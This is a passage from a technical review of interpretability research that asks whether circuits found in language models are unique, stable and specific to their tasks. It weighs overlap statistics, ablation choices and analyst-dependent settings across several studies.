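Here |E| is the number of edges in the full graph. The discarded edges carry zero, so a circuit has to do the task entirely on its own. (Chen and colleagues call a circuit that can do this a sheaf.)

Two circuits for indirect object identification (IOI), A with 1,158 edges and B with 1,289, both gave the right name the higher probability on every prompt. They shared only 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. For each of eight other benchmarks, mostly grammatical choices between words such as "herself" and "himself", the two circuits overlapped by 5–11%, and every circuit was at least 91% accurate.

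The two circuits share about twice as many edges as expected by chance, even though the search penalised sharing. Two random subgraphs of these sizes, drawn from GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, would share about 1,158 × 1,289 / 32,491, or 46 edges, and would rarely share more than 60. The overlap is therefore small but not accidental, although Chen and colleagues describe it as close to chance.

| IOI circuits compared | Edges per circuit | Shared by all | Expected by chance | Overlap |
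|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, with the penalty | 1,158 and 1,289 | 96 | 46 | 4.1% |
| Two, without the penalty | 897 and 971 | 292 | 27 | 18.5% |
| Twenty, with the penalty | 929 on average | 11 | 0 | 0.15% |
| Twenty, without the penalty | 987 on average | 20 | 0 | 0.30% |

Without the penalty, two runs that differ only in their random numbers share about eleven times as many edges as chance predicts. DiscoGP therefore tends to select certain edges, but it can avoid most of them when the penalty is applied. The 4.1% figure may also be near the lower limit. The first two circuits in the penalised series of twenty share 213 edges, an overlap of 13%.

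Together, the twenty penalised circuits use 7,382 edges, more than a fifth of the graph, and only 11 edges appear in all of them. Chen and colleagues take this shrinking intersection as evidence that the circuits don't converge on a common core. But this is a strict test, because an edge with an independent 90% chance of being in each circuit has only a 12% chance of being in all twenty.

The model still gets more than 90% of IOI prompts right when everything except the 11 edges is set to zero. Jaccard overlap can't show that these few shared edges matter far more than the roughly 900 others in each circuit. A and B overlap more in their components, at 64%, but each circuit touches about 70% of the components, and two random selections of that size would overlap by about 54%.

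### A circuit of three edges

Chen and colleagues then searched the 11 edges for the smallest subset that could still do the task. They found a chain of three edges: from the input to the first MLP block, from that block to the value input of head 7 in layer 10, and from that head to the output. By itself, the chain gets 86.7% of IOI prompts right.

The three-edge circuit is unlikely to work the way the model normally does. Wang and colleagues classified its attention head as a Negative Name Mover Head, which lowers the scores of the names it attends to. Here the head receives no information about where to attend, so it probably attends about equally to every earlier token. "John" appears twice in the sentence and "Mary" once, so the head would lower the score of "John" more. If this explanation is right, the circuit solves IOI by counting names, without the heads that detect duplicates or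 steer attention in the original account.

To test whether the edges are necessary, Chen and colleagues removed them from the full model, leaving the rest intact. Removing any one of the three lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, while removing any two lowered it to about 31%. The edges form a single chain, so removing one breaks it, and the model evidently works almost as well without it. The damage from removing a second edge must come through other paths that use these edges, and it is unclear which. Guessing would give 50%, so the damaged model picks the wrong name more often than the right one, which missing information alone would not explain.

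The three edges are harder to avoid all at once. When Chen and colleagues barred all three from the search, they found no circuit for IOI as a whole that was more than 80% accurate. When they searched separately on ABBA and BABA prompts, they found sparse, accurate circuits without any of the three. That fits Franco and colleagues' finding that GPT-2 small handles the two name orders differently. These experiments show that no single edge is essential to IOI, but they don't show that accurate circuits for the whole task can exist without a common core.

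### Many sums with the same result

Chen and colleagues argue that large models should be expected to have many circuits for a task, for a reason that comes down to counting. Suppose each edge adds a fixed amount to the model's outputs, so that a circuit's effect is the sum of what its edges contribute. List every output that matters, on every prompt, to get D numbers. If no edge changes any of these numbers by more than B, a circuit of s edges changes each by at most sB. Divide the range of each number into steps of size δ. The number of distinguishable results is then at most

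K = (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)^D

The number of possible circuits is the number of ways to choose s edges from the model's |E| edges. If there are more circuits than distinguishable results, at least two circuits must produce outputs that agree to within δ. If there are sufficiently many circuits, some agreeing pair must also share few edges. When the model normally scores the right answer far above the others, a small difference in its outputs won't change which answer it gives.

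The argument depends on three assumptions that are harder to accept than the counting:

- Contributions add up. This is reasonable for small changes to the full model, but an IOI circuit here discards more than 96% of the edges.
- The circuits agree with the model. The counting only shows that two circuits agree with each other, and they could both be wrong. The proof assumes separately that their outputs stay close to the full model's.
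- There are few outputs to match. Suppose one edge can change an output by at most δ. For circuits of 1,200 edges in GPT-2 small, the count then guarantees a match on up to about 660 numbers, such as the logit differences for 660 prompts, and fewer if the circuits must barely overlap. It guarantees nothing about matching all of the roughly 50,000 logits on even one prompt. The proof itself uses a simpler graph in which GPT-2 small has only 156 edges, and there the limit is about 20 numbers.

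The theorem makes it plausible that a loose standard such as accuracy allows many circuits, and that a stricter standard would allow fewer. Chen and colleagues found this in practice with another method, Edge Pruning. The least similar pair of IOI circuits had an overlap of 0.06 when the circuits only had to favour the right answer, and 0.34 when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token.

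*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) is a pilot study that gives an example of the same effect inside language models. Its questions take two steps. For example, to answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", the model must get from the film to Simba, then from Simba to Scar. Yavuz selected 12 neurons for each question and overwrote their activations with those from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). Across three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as Simba, in 28 of 32 cases, while overwriting 12 random neurons never had this effect.

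Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested all of them. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. Their effects were also close to additive. Suppose the right answer leads by 2.5 and six neurons can each reduce that lead by 1. Any three neurons are then enough to change the answer, which gives 20 minimal subsets and ten pairs of subsets with no neuron in common. If the right answer leads by 3.5, four neurons are needed, and any two subsets of four must share at least two. Whether the same six neurons look replaceable therefore depends on how confident the model is.

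The results followed this pattern, with disjoint subsets in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's preference was below 4 logits and in only 4 of the 13 where it was higher. Yavuz chose that cut-off after looking at some of the data, so the contrast is suggestive at best. Still, disjoint subsets can arise without two mechanisms when a researcher sets a threshold for a sum and looks for sets of terms that reach it.

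### Seventy-five circuits for copying

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested more directly whether different circuits mean different computations. In their copying task, the model sees five random words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five again, and should continue with the sixth. They varied only how common the words were in the models' training data.

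They ran ACDC on five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each model, they used three separate samples from each of four frequency bands and a mixed control, which produced 75 circuits. Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, with averages of 0.385 and 0.366 in the largest model. The circuits for rare words were also larger in all but the smallest model. Someone who compared only the edges could conclude that the model has a special mechanism for rare words.

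But even two circuits from the same band had an overlap of only 0.385, so most of the variation had nothing to do with frequency. Of the edges that appeared in only one band's circuits, just 1–2% recurred in all three samples. Makou and colleagues also took the edges found in every band, added one band's own edges, and measured how much accuracy improved on each band. The average gain on the other bands was between 81% and 97% of the gain on the edges' own band, which suggests that the added edges were not specialised.

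A core of edges that appeared in most conditions accounts for most of the performance. In the four models above 70 million parameters, these edges recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' accuracy. Edges that appeared in all five conditions recovered only 14–71%, with the lowest figures in the larger models. Makou and colleagues also swapped internal activations between prompts from different bands and report that the models could use them interchangeably. They call this combination of different edges and the same function "phantom specialisation".

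Seeing this depends on how strictly one tests a circuit. Suppose ACDC keeps one edge from a head that feeds hundreds of later inputs. In edge-level evaluation, only that edge carries the head's normal output, and the head's other edges carry its output on a corrupted prompt. In source-level evaluation, which most circuit studies use, keeping one edge means that all of the head's edges carry its normal output. This restores much of what the algorithm removed, so a circuit can pass mainly because of edges that aren't in it. Source-level evaluation raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

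A negative result like this could also come from tests that are too weak to detect a real difference. To check, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on an artificial task with two rules. One cue required the model to copy a token from the prompt, and the other required it to ignore the prompt and recall a memorised answer. Ablations confirmed that six of the trained models used different groups of components for the two rules. The same tests found differences in both structure and function in these six models.

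Some differences remained in the copying experiments. In the largest Pythia model, circuits found on rarer words were 92.1% accurate on more common ones, while circuits found on more common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger, and the pattern didn't appear in a second task, subject–verb agreement. Changing word frequency is also a mild test because it leaves the order and structure of the prompt alone, so the result doesn't conflict with GPT-2 small treating ABBA and BABA sentences differently.

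### What a working subgraph says about the intact model

Makou and colleagues conclude that one mechanism can yield many circuits, while Chen and colleagues conclude that a model contains many competing mechanisms. Part of the disagreement is over how much one can infer from a subgraph that does a task by itself about what the model does when nothing is switched off.

The inference is weaker than it looks. When most edges carry zero, the remaining components receive inputs that never occur in normal operation, so their outputs change too. An edge in the circuit may therefore carry a very different signal than it does in the intact model. DiscoGP also searches a huge number of subgraphs for one that answers correctly. This kind of pruning can find circuits that the model does not use, and the three-edge chain is probably one of them.

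Chen and colleagues' results also make it hard to regard A and B as two complete mechanisms. Deleting A lowers the model's accuracy to 46%, even though 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges remain, and deleting B also lowers it to 46%. If the circuits were independent, B should still be able to do the task without A. Either both circuits depend on the edges they share, or the rest of the model overrides what is left. The loss function also rewards circuits whose removal breaks the task, so the drop is partly a result of how the circuits were selected.

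Some redundancy appears only after damage, as with the Backup Name Mover Heads for IOI. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) described this more generally in *The Hydra Effect*. When they ablated an important attention layer, later parts of the model compensated. This can make a component look unnecessary even though the intact model relies on it. It can also cause a circuit to include a component that normally contributes very little.

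Chen and colleagues argue that their circuits are not backups because they are active in normal operation. But every edge in the intact model carries some signal, so activity alone doesn't rule out a backup. They also tested each circuit with more than 96% of the graph zeroed, which is the kind of damage that activates backups. Settling the question would require checking whether the circuit's components produce roughly the same signals in the intact model as they do when the circuit runs alone.

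If a model had several mechanisms for a task, removing one should leave the others working, and their internal signals should differ. If it had one mechanism that circuit-finding algorithms sample in different ways, the circuits should share a core, work on one another's prompts and use interchangeable signals. For copying, the evidence supports a single mechanism. For IOI, Chen and colleagues' circuits share a small core that performs most of the task, so they look more like repeated samples of one mechanism than twenty separate mechanisms. The two name orders are more likely to involve different mechanisms.

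Some of the variation between the circuits found for a task comes from arbitrary choices. ACDC, for example, checks the parallel heads within each layer in order of their index. When Chen and colleagues changed only that order, the IOI circuits averaged 353 edges, but only 174 edges appeared in all of them. With edge attribution patching, changing the names in the prompts produced a different circuit.

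### How much depends on the analyst

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much two competent researchers' results can differ because of such choices. Mahale did this because the EU's AI Act requires documentation of how high-risk systems work, and a description that depends on the analyst's settings would be poor evidence. The study searched for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small under 15,840 combinations of settings, varying the discovery objective, the kind of ablation, the corrupted prompts, the metric, the size rule, the wording and the random seed. Every setting came from a published implementation.

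Fewer than half of the combinations, 7,561, produced a circuit that met the combination's own size rule. The median overlap between pairs of these circuits was 4%. Mahale also converted each circuit into a short statement about which layers contribute most and how widely the circuit is spread across components. The most common statement, early layers and many components, came from 41% of the circuits. The next most common, late layers and few components, came from 28%.

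The 4% figure makes the disagreement look much larger than it is, because the circuits varied so much in size. About a third had 10 edges and more than a quarter had 10,000. A 10-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 10,000-edge circuit overlaps with it by only 0.1%. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size and considered only which layers they pointed to, 27% of pairs still disagreed, compared with 38% for random circuits. The circuits are therefore unstable, but they carry some information.

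Mahale also challenges the idea that different circuits share one mechanism. Circuits that share a mechanism should succeed and fail on the same prompts, but Mahale measured a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 0 means that two circuits agree no more than their accuracy alone would predict and 1 means that they agree completely.

Mahale's result is a weak reply to Makou and colleagues. The smallest circuits were only 51% accurate, which is close to guessing, so there was no reason to expect their errors to match. The largest were about 95% accurate and agreed on 92% of prompts, so their low kappa reflects only the few prompts that one of them got wrong. Makou and colleagues, by contrast, compared circuits that nearly all kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Mahale's result mainly shows that defensible settings often produce circuits that barely work.

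Yavuz and Mahale agree that the method of intervention matters a great deal. In a separate experiment on a smaller model, Yavuz found that zero-ablating 12 neurons cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, but replacing their values with those from other questions had almost no effect. The neurons output nearly the same values whatever the question, so zeroing them removed a constant that the model relied on rather than information about the question. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) likewise found that faithfulness scores change with seemingly minor details of the ablation.

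Both also found that wording matters little. In Yavuz's two-step questions, rephrasing a question barely changed the ranking of neuron subsets by effect (a correlation of 0.97 to 0.98), although the same neurons had little effect on other questions. In Mahale's experiment, pairs of circuits led to conflicting statements 73% of the time. Holding the metric constant lowered this to 59%, while holding the wording constant lowered it by less than one percentage point. Much of the variation therefore seems to come from the researcher's methods rather than from the model.

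A researcher can reduce some of this variation by repeating the search. When Makou and colleagues kept only the edges that most runs selected, accuracy rose by about five percentage points. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) treats a discovered circuit as a statistical estimate with a variance. For official documents, Mahale proposes that analysts declare every setting a competent analyst could defend, and accept a statement only if at least 80% of the resulting circuits support it, or 95% under a stricter standard. For IOI, 41% of the circuits supported the most common statement.

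A formal stability guarantee would prove that a given edge stays in the circuit when a limited number of prompts change. This would rule out circuits that depend on which prompts happened to be sampled. It wouldn't justify the choice of ablation or metric. It also wouldn't make the circuit unique, since an algorithm could be stable by always making the same arbitrary choice among ten equally good circuits.

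Finding the same edges repeatedly is more useful when we also know what they do. In Makou and colleagues' circuits, the edges that recurred across frequency bands included nearly all of a previously described copying mechanism. Some of its heads attend to the previous token, and others use that information to find an earlier match for the current token and copy what followed it.

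## Do different tasks have different circuits?

A circuit that appears reliably for one task might also appear for every other task, and then we would learn little from it about how the model does any of them. Li and Subramani therefore measured both consistency (whether the same circuit reappears for a task) and specificity (whether that circuit is particular to the task).

### Measuring consistency and specificity

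The experiments used six tasks. In Addition, the model adds two two-digit numbers, and in Boolean Logic it evaluates expressions such as "true and (false or true)". In IOI (indirect object identification), it completes a sentence with the correct name. The other three tasks are multiple choice. In CopyColors the model picks the colour of an object described in a short passage, and ARC Easy and ARC Challenge consist of science exam questions. The five models, which have between 2.6 and 4 billion parameters, are Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each with and without extra training to follow instructions, and Qwen3-4B.

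Each of a task's n = 1,000 prompts has its own circuit Cᵢ, the top-scoring K% of units, and the task's circuit contains the units that recur in at least a share P of them:

S_P = { c : (1/n) Σᵢ 1[c ∈ Cᵢ] ≥ P }

Here 1[c ∈ Cᵢ] is 1 if unit c is in the prompt's circuit and 0 if it isn't. The main results use K = 10% and P = 50%. Consistency is then the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit, which they call reuse:

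reuse = (1/n) Σᵢ |S_P ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

If every prompt's circuit has 20 units and 15 of them belong to the task's circuit, reuse is 75%. If each prompt's circuit were a random 10% of the units, no unit would appear in close to half of the circuits, and reuse would be zero.

For specificity, let Δ(A, B) be the accuracy that task A loses when task B's circuit is missing. With T tasks, the specificity gap of task A is

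gap(A) = Δ(A, A) − (1/(T − 1)) Σ_{B ≠ A} Δ(A, B)

If Addition loses 70 percentage points without its own circuit and an average of 40 without another task's, its gap is 30 points. A gap of zero means losing another task's circuit does as much harm, on average, as losing its own.

Li and Subramani did all this for components and again for single neurons in the MLP blocks. They scored the units with both EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP). RelP multiplies the same difference in activations by a signal from a modified backward pass instead of by the ordinary gradient.

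| Units and scoring method | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Mean gap, zero ablation (points) | Mean gap, mean ablation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Component circuits are consistent but hardly specific to their task, while neuron circuits are specific but hardly consistent. Neither kind of circuit both describes the whole task and is specific to it.

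### Nearly every circuit contains most of the MLP blocks

Under EAP-IG, the component circuits of two different tasks have an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 72% of their components. In the Gemma models, overlap between tasks ranged from 0.62 to 1.00, and the circuits for Boolean Logic and IOI were identical.

The make-up of the circuits explains much of this. An MLP block counts as one component but contains thousands of neurons, so it tends to score higher than an attention head. In Gemma 2 2B, the top 10% is 24 components, of which 20 to 24 are MLP blocks, depending on the task. The model has only 26 MLP blocks, so any two circuits with at least 20 each must share at least 14, and high overlap was guaranteed whatever the tasks were. Circuits for individual prompts contain, on average, 17 to 28 of the 28 MLP blocks in Llama 3.2 3B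 and 30 to 35 of the 36 in Qwen3-4B.

A gap near zero is unsurprising, because a model without most of its MLP blocks can do very little. Li and Subramani's rerun with mean ablation rules out the explanation that the harm comes from setting outputs to an unnatural value of zero. But the problem remains, because replacing the outputs of most MLP blocks with their averages also stops most of the model's processing of the prompt.

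The same problem affects necessity. The addition circuit in Gemma 2 2B contains about 24 MLP blocks, which leaves only two for the random control set. No control can match the circuit's number of MLP blocks, so the necessity of 0.56 for EAP-IG circuits is probably too high.

RelP gives a slightly better test. Its circuits in the two Gemma models contain at most about half of the MLP blocks, and their specificity gaps are 13.1 and 13.7 points. In the Llama and Qwen models, RelP circuits usually contain more than half of the blocks, and the gaps lie between −1.0 and 1.1 points. Five models from three families are too few to establish a trend, but specificity seems to appear where ablation leaves more of the model intact. The test is limited by the low necessity of RelP circuits. Ablating one does little more harm than ablating random components, and a circuit that the task barely needs can't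 have a large specificity gap.

High reuse isn't good evidence of a task mechanism either, because the same components can recur across prompts for a task the model can't yet do. Li and Subramani tracked another model, OLMo-2-1B, through its training, using a stricter threshold of P = 95%. Reuse was highest early on, at 44–67% across tasks, when the model was still close to chance on Addition, CopyColors and the ARC questions. It then fell to between 0% and 26% for most of the remaining training.

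### What is left after removing the shared parts

Two tasks could share most of their components and still have a few important ones of their own. To look for these, Li and Subramani took the strictest component circuits, which keep only components that appeared for all 1,000 prompts. They divided each pair of circuits into a shared core, a part found only in task A's circuit and a part found only in task B's, then ablated each part separately.

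Ablating the shared core did the most harm on every task except Addition. Ablating the parts exclusive to one task generally harmed other tasks about as much as that task, or more. For Boolean Logic, IOI and CopyColors, the exclusive parts also had low necessity. Li and Subramani suggest that these components are either noise from the scoring method or relevant to the task but unable to support it alone.

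Ablating the components found only in the addition circuit, however, removed 95% of accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks. So at least one of the six tasks relies on whole components that the others can largely do without. Addition is also the only task that requires calculating with numbers, so we can't tell from these tasks whether those components serve addition specifically or arithmetic in general.

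In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits for all six tasks share 17 components, of which 14 are MLP blocks and three are attention heads. One head sends 7.9 times as much attention to the marker at the start of the text as to the prompt itself, a common pattern called an attention sink. Another attends mostly to the prompt, including the digits in Addition, the true and false values in Boolean Logic and the names in IOI. The third attends to the answer labels in the multiple-choice tasks. These components look general-purpose, although Li and Subramani didn't analyse the MLP blocks, which make up most of the set.

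### Neuron circuits

Circuits made of individual neurons separate tasks much more clearly. Except for the two sets of ARC questions, the neuron circuits of different tasks hardly overlap, and ablating a task's own circuit hurts performance on that task far more than ablating another task's circuit. The circuits are also small: under EAP-IG, they contain between about 160 and 6,900 neurons, fewer than a single MLP block in any of the models.

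This makes the comparison with component circuits less direct. Ablating a neuron circuit removes at most about 3% of the model's MLP neurons, while ablating a component circuit often removes most of them. Li and Subramani's results suggest that the amount removed matters. When they used larger neuron circuits (K = 30%), the gaps fell to 18.1 points under EAP-IG and 14.8 under RelP. At K = 1%, Addition's component circuit was specific in most models. Part of the difference between neuron and component circuits therefore comes from the size of the ablation.

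Reuse of 3.9% means that about 96% of the neurons in a typical prompt's circuit are not in the task's circuit. This doesn't necessarily mean that every prompt has a different mechanism, because reuse counts all neurons equally, and many of the more than 20,000 neurons in a prompt's top 10% may contribute very little. The few that recur are important, since removing them lowers the models' accuracy by about half, beyond the drop from removing random neurons. Still, reuse stayed far below the level for components even with a smaller share of top-scoring neurons. Some variation between prompts is also expected, given Nikankin and colleagues' finding that different sums rely on different neurons.

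IOI is an exception. Ablating its neuron circuit leaves IOI accuracy unchanged, so the circuit's specificity can't be measured. One likely reason is that attention heads perform most of the computation in the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues described, and the neuron version of the graph contains no heads. Boolean Logic is also uninformative, because its accuracy was already near chance. Four of the five models answered only 57–72% of its questions correctly, when guessing would give 50%, which left ablation little accuracy to remove.

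### Features in Gemma 2 2B

Li and Subramani also checked whether features combine the consistency of components with the specificity of neurons. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The ones they chose are publicly available for Gemma 2 2B and divide the residual stream after each of the model's 26 layers into features, 425,984 in total.

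Feature circuits behaved much like neuron circuits. Their average specificity gap was 28.3% of a task's normal accuracy, compared with 29.7% for neurons and −0.2% for components. Mean reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, while components had at least 91% reuse on every task. Most of the improvement over neurons came from Addition, where reuse rose from 4% to 41%. Li and Subramani also tested larger dictionaries on three tasks, but these didn't raise reuse further. The clearest advantage of feature circuits was their smaller size. They averaged 226 features, compared with 2,242 neurons in neuron circuits, with similar necessity and specificity.

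Ablating the 256 features that recurred across IOI prompts left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each prompt's own top features sharply reduced the probability of the right name. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name change from prompt to prompt. If so, a circuit built only from recurring features would leave out the ones that perform the task.

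This check covers one model, and the autoencoders missed between 6% and 53% of the variation in its activations on these prompts, depending on the layer. Li and Subramani held that remainder fixed, so ablating features couldn't affect any task information it contained.

### Changing the method changes the circuit more than changing the task

EAP-IG and RelP often identify different components as important. For the same model and task, their component circuits have an average overlap of only 0.23. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap would share about 37% of their components, compared with 72% for the EAP-IG circuits of two different tasks. RelP's circuits are often smaller, which limits the possible overlap, but the difference in size is far too small to explain an overlap of 0.23.

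An overlap of 0.56 between the circuits for two tasks therefore reflects both the model and EAP-IG's tendency to select MLP blocks for every task. Low overlap is no easier to interpret, because two circuits for the same task can have little in common, as the alternative circuits for IOI showed. A researcher who finds an overlap of 0.2 between the circuits for two tasks needs to know what overlap the same procedure gives when run twice on one task. Otherwise, they can't tell whether the tasks use different parts of the model or the search is just unstable.

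This weakens the argument from overlap more than the argument from ablation, because the specificity gap measures how ablation changes the model's answers. Both scoring methods gave large gaps for neurons and much smaller ones for components, so that contrast is better supported than any particular list of components.

### Grammar and reasoning

Even if individual tasks don't have separate circuits, groups of tasks might. Neuroscientists have identified a network in the human brain that responds to language but not to arithmetic or to reasoning about other people's thoughts. *Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2026) looked for a similar division in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Its formal tasks concern the form of language, such as matching a verb to its subject or giving the plural of an invented word.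 Its functional tasks, which include IOI, concern what people use language for, such as recalling capitals, comparing years and keeping track of objects.

For each task, Hanna and colleagues took the smallest set of top-scoring edges that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance. The circuits were small, averaging between 0.4% and 4.75% of the edges, and had little in common. The median overlap was 0.15 between two formal tasks, and 0.11 both between two functional tasks and between a formal and a functional task. If the models had a single network for grammar, the formal circuits should overlap much more.

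Nearly all of these overlaps are higher than random circuits would produce, and some similar tasks share more. The circuits for naming a country's capital and for naming the country a capital belongs to had an overlap of 0.43. The circuits for IOI, tracking objects in boxes and recalling an object's colour had an average overlap of 0.27. This fits with Merullo and colleagues' earlier finding that the IOI and coloured-object circuits in GPT-2 Medium shared 78% of their attention heads. Hanna and colleagues note that edge overlap may reach only 0.3 or 0.4 even for fairly similar tasks, so 0.27 is moderately high by this standard.

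These figures are much lower than Li and Subramani's 0.56, but both studies found that unrelated tasks use the same MLP blocks. Every circuit that Hanna and colleagues found contained every MLP block in the model, and most of the edges common to all tasks connected one MLP block to another. Two circuits can contain the same blocks but connect them differently, so comparing only their components can miss differences in their edges.

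That is at most part of the explanation, because overlap remained low for most pairs when Hanna and colleagues counted components instead. The studies also used different tasks and different ways of choosing a circuit's size. Li and Subramani scored units by their effect on the probability of the right answer, whereas Hanna and colleagues compared right answers with wrong ones. A comparison cancels out anything that helps both answers equally, such as recognising that the next word should be a name, so it may exclude more of the general-purpose parts. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters most.

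Hanna and colleagues also ran each task's circuit on the other tasks and measured its faithfulness there. The median was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks. Between the two groups, the medians were 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. Each circuit recovers at least 85% of performance on its own task, but most are nearly useless on the other tasks. Unstable searches can't easily explain this, because a different circuit found for the same task would still do that task.

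Although these medians differ little, the formal tasks formed their own group when Hanna and colleagues clustered tasks by which circuits could perform them. The grouping was clearer for circuits made of components or neurons. Clustering by overlap did not separate the formal tasks from the others. Hanna and colleagues suggest that the models have a pool of mechanisms for grammar and that each formal task may use different parts of it.

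Ablating another task's circuit does as much harm as ablating the task's own, but running the model on another task's circuit hardly works at all. The two results are compatible. If every task needs the MLP blocks, ablating any circuit that contains most of them will damage every task. But those blocks aren't enough by themselves, and the heads and connections that a task also needs may differ from one task to the next. Tasks would then have different circuits overall, even though the parts that do the most damage when removed are largely the same.

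### Attention heads on their own

If the MLP blocks account for so much of the sharing, attention heads should separate tasks better. *K-MSHC* (Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty, 2025) provides some evidence for this. It searched a larger model, Gemma-9B, for the heads that matter to three tasks. The model had to judge whether a sentence was grammatical ("that actress" versus "that actresses"), whether a sum was correct, and whether an arithmetic story was correct.

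Chowdhary and colleagues disabled heads in the layers that mattered most and looked for a small set in which restoring any ten heads would recover at least a quarter of the lost performance. They repeated the search 20 times per task and ranked the heads by how often it selected them. They call the most consistently selected heads super-heads, and these overlapped minimally between any two tasks. Even checking sums and checking arithmetic stories relied on largely different super-heads. When they included the weaker heads, the sets for grammar and sums overlapped by about 20%.

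This agrees with the idea that tasks share general machinery and differ in a few important heads, but the evidence is weak. The selected heads varied somewhat between searches. Small sets also overlap less than large ones by chance alone, and Chowdhary and colleagues don't compare their figures with random sets. They measured performance by training a simple classifier on the model's final layer, so a head counts as important if it helps the classifier separate right from wrong, whether or not the model uses that information to answer. The study covers only one model.

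### Donkey Kong transistors

Neuron circuits come closest to giving each task its own part of the model. But a part can be specific to one behaviour in every test without having that behaviour as its function. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) showed this with the chip inside an early Atari games console, which people understand completely. They applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the chip to see whether they would reveal how it works.

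"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" removed each of a chip's 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 were each necessary for only one or two of the games. Removing some of these stopped only one game, so by the logic of ablation one could call them Donkey Kong transistors or Space Invaders transistors.

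Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading". The transistors carry out simple functions, such as part of an addition, and one game happens to need a function that the other two don't. The finding is unlikely to hold for other games. Testing a fourth game could only shorten the list of transistors that Donkey Kong alone requires, because the new game might need some of them too.

Neuron circuits have the same weakness, since their specificity was measured against five other tasks. Neurons that are necessary for Addition but not for IOI might also be necessary for reading dates or counting items in a list, which Li and Subramani didn't test. A large gap shows that two tasks depend on different neurons, but not what those neurons compute or whether they form a unit.

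An engineer would divide the chip into registers that store values, an arithmetic unit, and an instruction decoder, and all three games use these parts. Jonas and Kording suggest that removing transistors could have been more informative if they had been able to isolate a single function, perhaps by making the processor repeat one mathematical operation at every step.

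## When two tasks share a component, do they share a computation?

All three games on the Atari chip use its arithmetic unit, and each uses it to do arithmetic. An attention head that appears in two circuits need not do the same thing in both. There are three possible explanations for the overlap:

- The tasks share an algorithm. Both need the same steps, and the model carries them out with the same components, connected in the same way.
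- Both tasks need general machinery. The component does something that nearly all text requires, so it appears in the circuits of tasks that have little else in common.
- Unrelated functions sit in one component. Each task uses a different function, and the overlap is an accident of where training put them.

Li and Subramani suggest that their component circuits overlapped so much because a component can serve unrelated functions and because some components do general work, such as storing knowledge or adjusting information about word order.

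An overlap score can't distinguish between these explanations. Telling them apart requires knowing which other tasks use the component and what it does in each one.

| Explanation | Tasks that use the component | What it does in two of those tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Shared algorithm | Those that need the same steps | The same step, with the same effect on later components |
| General machinery | Nearly all | The same thing, which is specific to neither task |
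| Unrelated functions | No clear pattern | Different things, which one could in principle disable separately |

More than one row can apply to the same component. An MLP block with thousands of neurons could easily do some general processing and also implement functions that only a few tasks use.

### Overlap with nothing in common

A simple calculation shows how much overlap can arise by accident. Suppose each task uses m features, and no feature serves both tasks. Each feature sits in exactly one of the model's N heads, and every head is equally likely to hold it, wherever the other features are. A task's circuit consists of all the heads that hold at least one of its features. The probability that a given head is in the circuit is

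p = 1 − (1 − 1/N)^m

The two circuits then share about Np² of the N(2p − p²) heads that appear in either, so their Jaccard overlap is about p / (2 − p).

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. If two tasks have no features in common and each uses 40, each circuit contains about 35 heads and the two circuits share eight or nine, an overlap of 0.14. If each task instead uses 200 features, still with none in common, each circuit contains about 108 heads and the overlap is 0.60.

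We would also expect these overlaps between random sets of 35 or 108 heads, so a comparison with random sets would expose them. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), which compares the heads involved in sycophancy and lying, includes this comparison. It takes the top K heads for each task, with K close to the square root of N, the total number of heads, so chance alone would produce about one shared head (K²/N).

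Overlap above chance doesn't prove that two tasks share anything either. If training had put features in only half of GPT-2 small's heads, two tasks with 40 features each would use about 31 heads each and overlap by 0.27. Random sets of 31 heads drawn from all 144 would overlap by only 0.12. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* also compares its results with heads shuffled within each layer. This corrects for differences in how much layers are used, but not for differences between heads in the same layer.

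The amount of overlap also depends on the other assumptions. Features that spread across several heads would make the circuits larger and increase the overlap. A strict cut-off would remove heads that hold only minor features, which would usually reduce the overlap. Nobody knows how many features a real task uses, so we can't use the calculation to work out how much of a measured overlap is accidental.

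### Names and colours

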